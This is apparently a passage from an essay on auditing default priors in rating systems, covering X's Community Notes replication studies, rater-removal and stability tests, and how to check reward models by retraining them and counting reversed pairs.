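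| Video | Long-run average | Average of five ratings | Score from five ratings | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking 1 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.2 | +0.2 |
| Cooking 2 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | −0.3 |
| Cooking 3 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | −0.1 |
| Cooking 4 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Repair 1 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 | −0.5 |
| Repair 2 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 | −0.7 |
| Repair 3 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 3.8 | −0.6 |
| Repair 4 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.5 | −0.3 |

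The average error is −0.05 for cooking videos and −0.53 for repair videos. If single ratings have a standard deviation of one star, the average of four such errors has a standard error of about 0.11, so the error for repair videos is far too large to be luck.

For cooking videos, the prior reduces the typical error (the root mean square) from 0.32 to 0.19 stars. For repair videos, it raises the typical error from 0.26 to 0.55. If nine in ten of the site's videos were like the cooking ones, the overall error would fall from 0.32 to 0.25, and the prior would look successful to anyone who saw only that total. A separate prior mean of 4.1 for repair videos would cut their typical error to 0.15, though the site should check this on videos it didn't use to calculate the 4.1.

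The result also depends on which ratings the auditor keeps. In Goyal and colleagues' test of Community Notes, the standard model's scores from the first ten ratings correlated at 0.49 with its later scores, compared with 0.59 for ten ratings chosen at random. With 40 ratings, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.88. New items have ratings only from early raters, so keeping five ratings at random would make a system look better than it is.

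Goyal and colleagues put both sets of scores on a common scale, with the same mean and spread, before comparing them. This makes sense for comparing rankings, but it removes any error that lowers all the early scores together, as a low default does. An audit should also report the average signed error for each group in the original units.

The test's main weakness is that it uses only items that became popular. These may differ from items that never did. For example, the Netflix films with more ratings tended to have higher averages. If the default kept good items out of sight, those items never collected enough ratings to enter the test.

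### Ask people chosen at random

A site can learn about the items its default hides only by showing them to somebody. It can pick items at random, including unrated ones, ask randomly chosen people to rate them, and compare those ratings with the existing verdicts. X's population-sampled ratings work roughly like this, and X labels them in its public data.

Laprevotte kept these ratings out of the precedent rule's calculations so they could serve as a check. Applying the rule once each note's status locked, rather than as ratings arrived, added only 22,351 notes but raised the share of helpful ratings from 85.8% to 91.0%, about the same as for X's own published notes. Both percentages pool ratings across notes, so notes with more sampled ratings count for more.

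Such comparisons need many ratings. If about 86% of ratings are helpful, distinguishing a difference of five percentage points between two groups of notes from chance takes roughly 400 ratings in each group. A difference of one point takes nearly 10,000 in each. Ratings of the same note tend to agree, which raises both numbers.

Inviting people at random doesn't remove the bias that comes from who accepts. X also invites only Community Notes contributors, so a random sample of them will share whatever leaning contributors have on average.

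### Rerun the published code

Community Notes is one of the few large systems that outsiders can run for themselves. X releases new data daily and explains how to start a run with a single command, but a full run is slow. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) used only the algorithm's first phase on the data up to May 2026, which kept the run under 24 hours. The paper also names the exact version of the code, which any audit should do. Alimohammadi and colleagues used the December 2022 version and repeated their analysis with the May 2025 release, which has different regularization.

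Before changing anything, an auditor should check that the unchanged code reproduces the published verdicts. In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the code on about 1.79 million notes and 150 million ratings, and 99.7% of the resulting statuses matched X's.

A high match rate is fairly easy to reach on this test, because most notes stay at Needs More Ratings and a program that gave every note that status would also score well. The 0.3% that didn't match is about 5,400 notes. Even if all of them were among the roughly 10% of notes that X published, 97% of the published notes would match.

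The lock on older notes raises a bigger question, because X's code normally keeps the recorded status of any note more than two weeks old. At the rate people were writing notes in 2025, only about 30,000 would have been newer than that. If the replication left the lock on and all the mismatches fell among those newer notes, the match rate for notes the code rescored could be as low as 82%. The match rate for unlocked notes alone would be more informative.

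A rebuilt model can differ from X's published results much more than the official code does. In Laprevotte's version of Core, only 59.2% of the notes that X published meet both the helpfulness threshold and the viewpoint limit. X also publishes notes based on its other models, which explains some of the gap.

### Remove the most active raters

In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (February 2026), Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues used the official code to test how much the verdicts depend on a few people. They had 184 million ratings from about 1.3 million raters, and the most active fifth of raters had supplied about 80% of the ratings. They turned off the lock, scored all the notes, and then rescored them without the ratings from the 10 most active raters, the 100 most active, and so on up to the 10,000 most active.

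Without the top ten raters, 4,587 (3.0%) of the 152,565 notes rated Helpful lost that status, and 7,768 notes stopped being Not Helpful. Nudo and colleagues compared whole lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of notes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. When they removed 10,000 raters, about 0.8% of the total (the paper misprints this as 0.007%), the similarity between the Not Helpful lists with and without those raters fell to 69%. Two lists of equal length with that similarity have about 82% of their notes in common.

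The experiment shows that ten people can affect thousands of verdicts, but not that their influence is out of proportion to the work they do. Very active raters supply a large share of the data, and deleting the same number of ratings at random would also have changed some verdicts. Nudo and colleagues didn't include that comparison. Deleting ratings also weakens the prior, because X scales its penalty by the average number of ratings per note. If a rerun removes a fifth of all ratings, the prior's weight falls by about a fifth. To isolate the raters' effect, an auditor should hold that weight constant.

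### Follow verdicts over time

Later ratings of a published note provide another check. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that X had displayed between December 2022 and June 2024. Of these, 13,202 (30.2%) later lost their Helpful status. The odds of losing it were 18% higher for notes on political posts than for notes on other topics, and 31% lower for notes on science.

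Chance alone would produce some of these reversals, as it did with the early batting averages, but raters also changed their behaviour. In the first hours after a note appeared, ratings came in 39% faster overall, 90% faster for notes that later disappeared and 17% faster for those that stayed. People with views similar to the writer's became more supportive, and people with opposing views became more critical.

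Chuai and colleagues then reran the scoring code without the opponents' ratings from after the note appeared. The scores of the notes that had disappeared rose most, which is almost inevitable because deleting mostly critical ratings will raise almost any score. A fairer run also left out ratings from the writer's allies, who had supplied over three times as many ratings as the opponents in the hours around display. The scores of these notes still rose substantially. Part of that rise may come from the model itself, because a "helpful" rating from an ally can lower a note's score.

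A note that loses its status isn't necessarily bad. The Columbia Journalism Review found people on Telegram organizing to push displayed notes back to Needs More Ratings. The stability study also covers only notes that X had displayed, so it excludes any good notes that never left their default.

An auditor can test a default on simulated ratings, because the auditor decides in advance which notes are good. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) ran X's code on such ratings. According to Laprevotte's summary, it found that a coordinated minority of 5–20% of raters can suppress the helpful notes they target. The weakness of this approach is that simulated raters behave only as the researchers expect real ones to.

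### Retrain the reward model

For a reward model, the equivalent of rerunning the code is training the model again. An auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Collect pairs of answers to familiar prompts and to novel ones, and keep them fixed.
2. Retrain the reward model several times, changing only the random seed, only the base model, or only a penalty.
3. For each change, count the pairs that the new model orders differently from the one in use.
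4. Compare the rates for familiar and novel prompts, and ask people to judge a sample of the pairs whose order changed.

If retraining with a new random seed reverses the ranking of 5% of familiar pairs and 25% of novel ones, random variation in training determines many more of the novel rankings. Pairs with nearly equal scores should be counted separately, because reversing two equally good answers does little harm.

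Counting reversed pairs is better than comparing scores. Banerjee and colleagues trained their ten reward models on a shared, frozen base, so that only the heads differed, and compared their scores on chat, safety and reasoning prompts from RewardBench. For a typical answer, the scores had a standard deviation of more than 1.7 points. In a Bradley–Terry model, a lead of that size means an 85% chance of being preferred. They also showed that constant offsets could not explain all of the variation. But differences of scale could explain some of it, since doubling all of a model's scores changes the gaps between answers without changing their order.

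Because the base was frozen, the ten models took little compute to train, but they shared any errors in its features. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed part of this problem by varying the pretraining seed, and Christian and colleagues by varying the base model. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) offers a useful example of a thorough design, although it studies the preferences of language models, not reward models. It combines five training sequences, three base models, three seeds and eleven data mixtures, for a total of 495 final training runs. It reruns every stage with each seed, so differences from early stages can carry through to later ones. Training on unbalanced political data amplified the imbalance with all three seeds.

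None of these studies changed only a penalty. If an auditor turned off weight decay and almost no pairs reversed, that would not show that human feedback had decided the rankings. The penalty may have been too weak to matter, since weight decay can leave an otherwise untouched weight almost unchanged in a short training run.

### Agreement can be shared error

Versions of a system that all give the same verdict may still share an error. Suppose an ensemble has five models, and each chooses the better answer 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five agree on only 17% of pairs of answers, but when they agree, they are right almost 99% of the time. If the five are near-copies, they agree on almost every pair but are right only about 70% of the time.

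Most of the tests above compare versions that share data or assumptions, so they can miss errors common to all the versions. Video E kept its recommendation under every prior in the range, but if its maker's friends had supplied all 20 ratings, all of those versions would be wrong. An early score can also match a later one because both rely on the same misplaced neutral point. Gamba and colleagues note that real ratings offer no standard for checking that point.

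Using evidence from outside the system can avoid this circularity. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared 1.9 million notes with separate data on political ideology from 13 countries. The comparison makes it possible to check the viewpoints that the model infers from ratings, though the outside data rest on their own assumptions about who counts as left, right or neutral.

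Disagreement is easier to interpret. If two defensible versions of the default lead to opposite verdicts on an item, the evidence so far isn't enough to decide the verdict. The auditor needs new judgments of the item to find out which version is wrong.

### What outsiders can't check

In a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, one group of researchers wrote that they could analyze Community Notes only because X shares its code and data. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* reports that Meta and TikTok share neither with researchers. Laprevotte cites Meta's figure that its version of Community Notes published only 6% of proposed notes. Outsiders can't tell whether that rate is low because of a strict default, a shortage of raters or poor notes.

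| What the developer keeps private | What outsiders can't establish |
|---|---|
| Scoring code and settings | Which verdicts another prior would change |
| Individual ratings | Whether scores based on a few ratings hold up |
| The reward model | How it orders answers to a novel prompt |
| The reward model's training data | Whether people judged anything similar, and whether a retrained model would agree |

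Sometimes outsiders can work out a hidden prior. If a site uses a weighted average and displays each item's score, average and number of ratings, the score of an unrated item is the prior mean. The prior weight then follows from any rated item:

k = n × (average − score) / (score − prior mean)

For video C, this gives 4 × (4.00 − 3.44)/(3.44 − 3.00), or about 5. Rounding makes an estimate from a single item imprecise, but a few dozen items would be enough to determine the value.

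That shortcut isn't available for a private reward model, because chatbot users see only the chatbot's answers, which also depend on the reference model and the rest of its training. If a reward model is public but its preference data are private, outsiders can do only half of the audit, because they can score new pairs but can't retrain the model.

A developer who wants others to be able to check a default should publish:

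- the score and verdict that an item gets with no ratings
- the prior weight as a number of ratings, and how it changes as the system grows
- the reason for the setting, with the other values the developer tried and their results
- the number of verdicts that flip across a stated range of priors, by group and by number of ratings
- the average error of scores based on a few ratings, with its sign, for each group
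- the exact version of the code, and a dated record of changes to the settings
- for a reward model, the base model, the penalties, the kinds of prompts missing from its training data, and how often retraining reverses its choices on novel prompts

X publishes its scoring code and ratings, but it develops the code internally and releases it when it deploys an update. Outsiders can therefore see the settings X chose, but not necessarily the ones it tried and rejected.

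Publishing detailed ratings can also expose the people who gave them, and publishing exact thresholds helps organized groups plan an attack. A developer with good reasons to keep ratings private could give independent auditors confidential access and let them publish the flip counts and errors. Readers would have to trust the auditors, but they would learn how many verdicts the default had decided.
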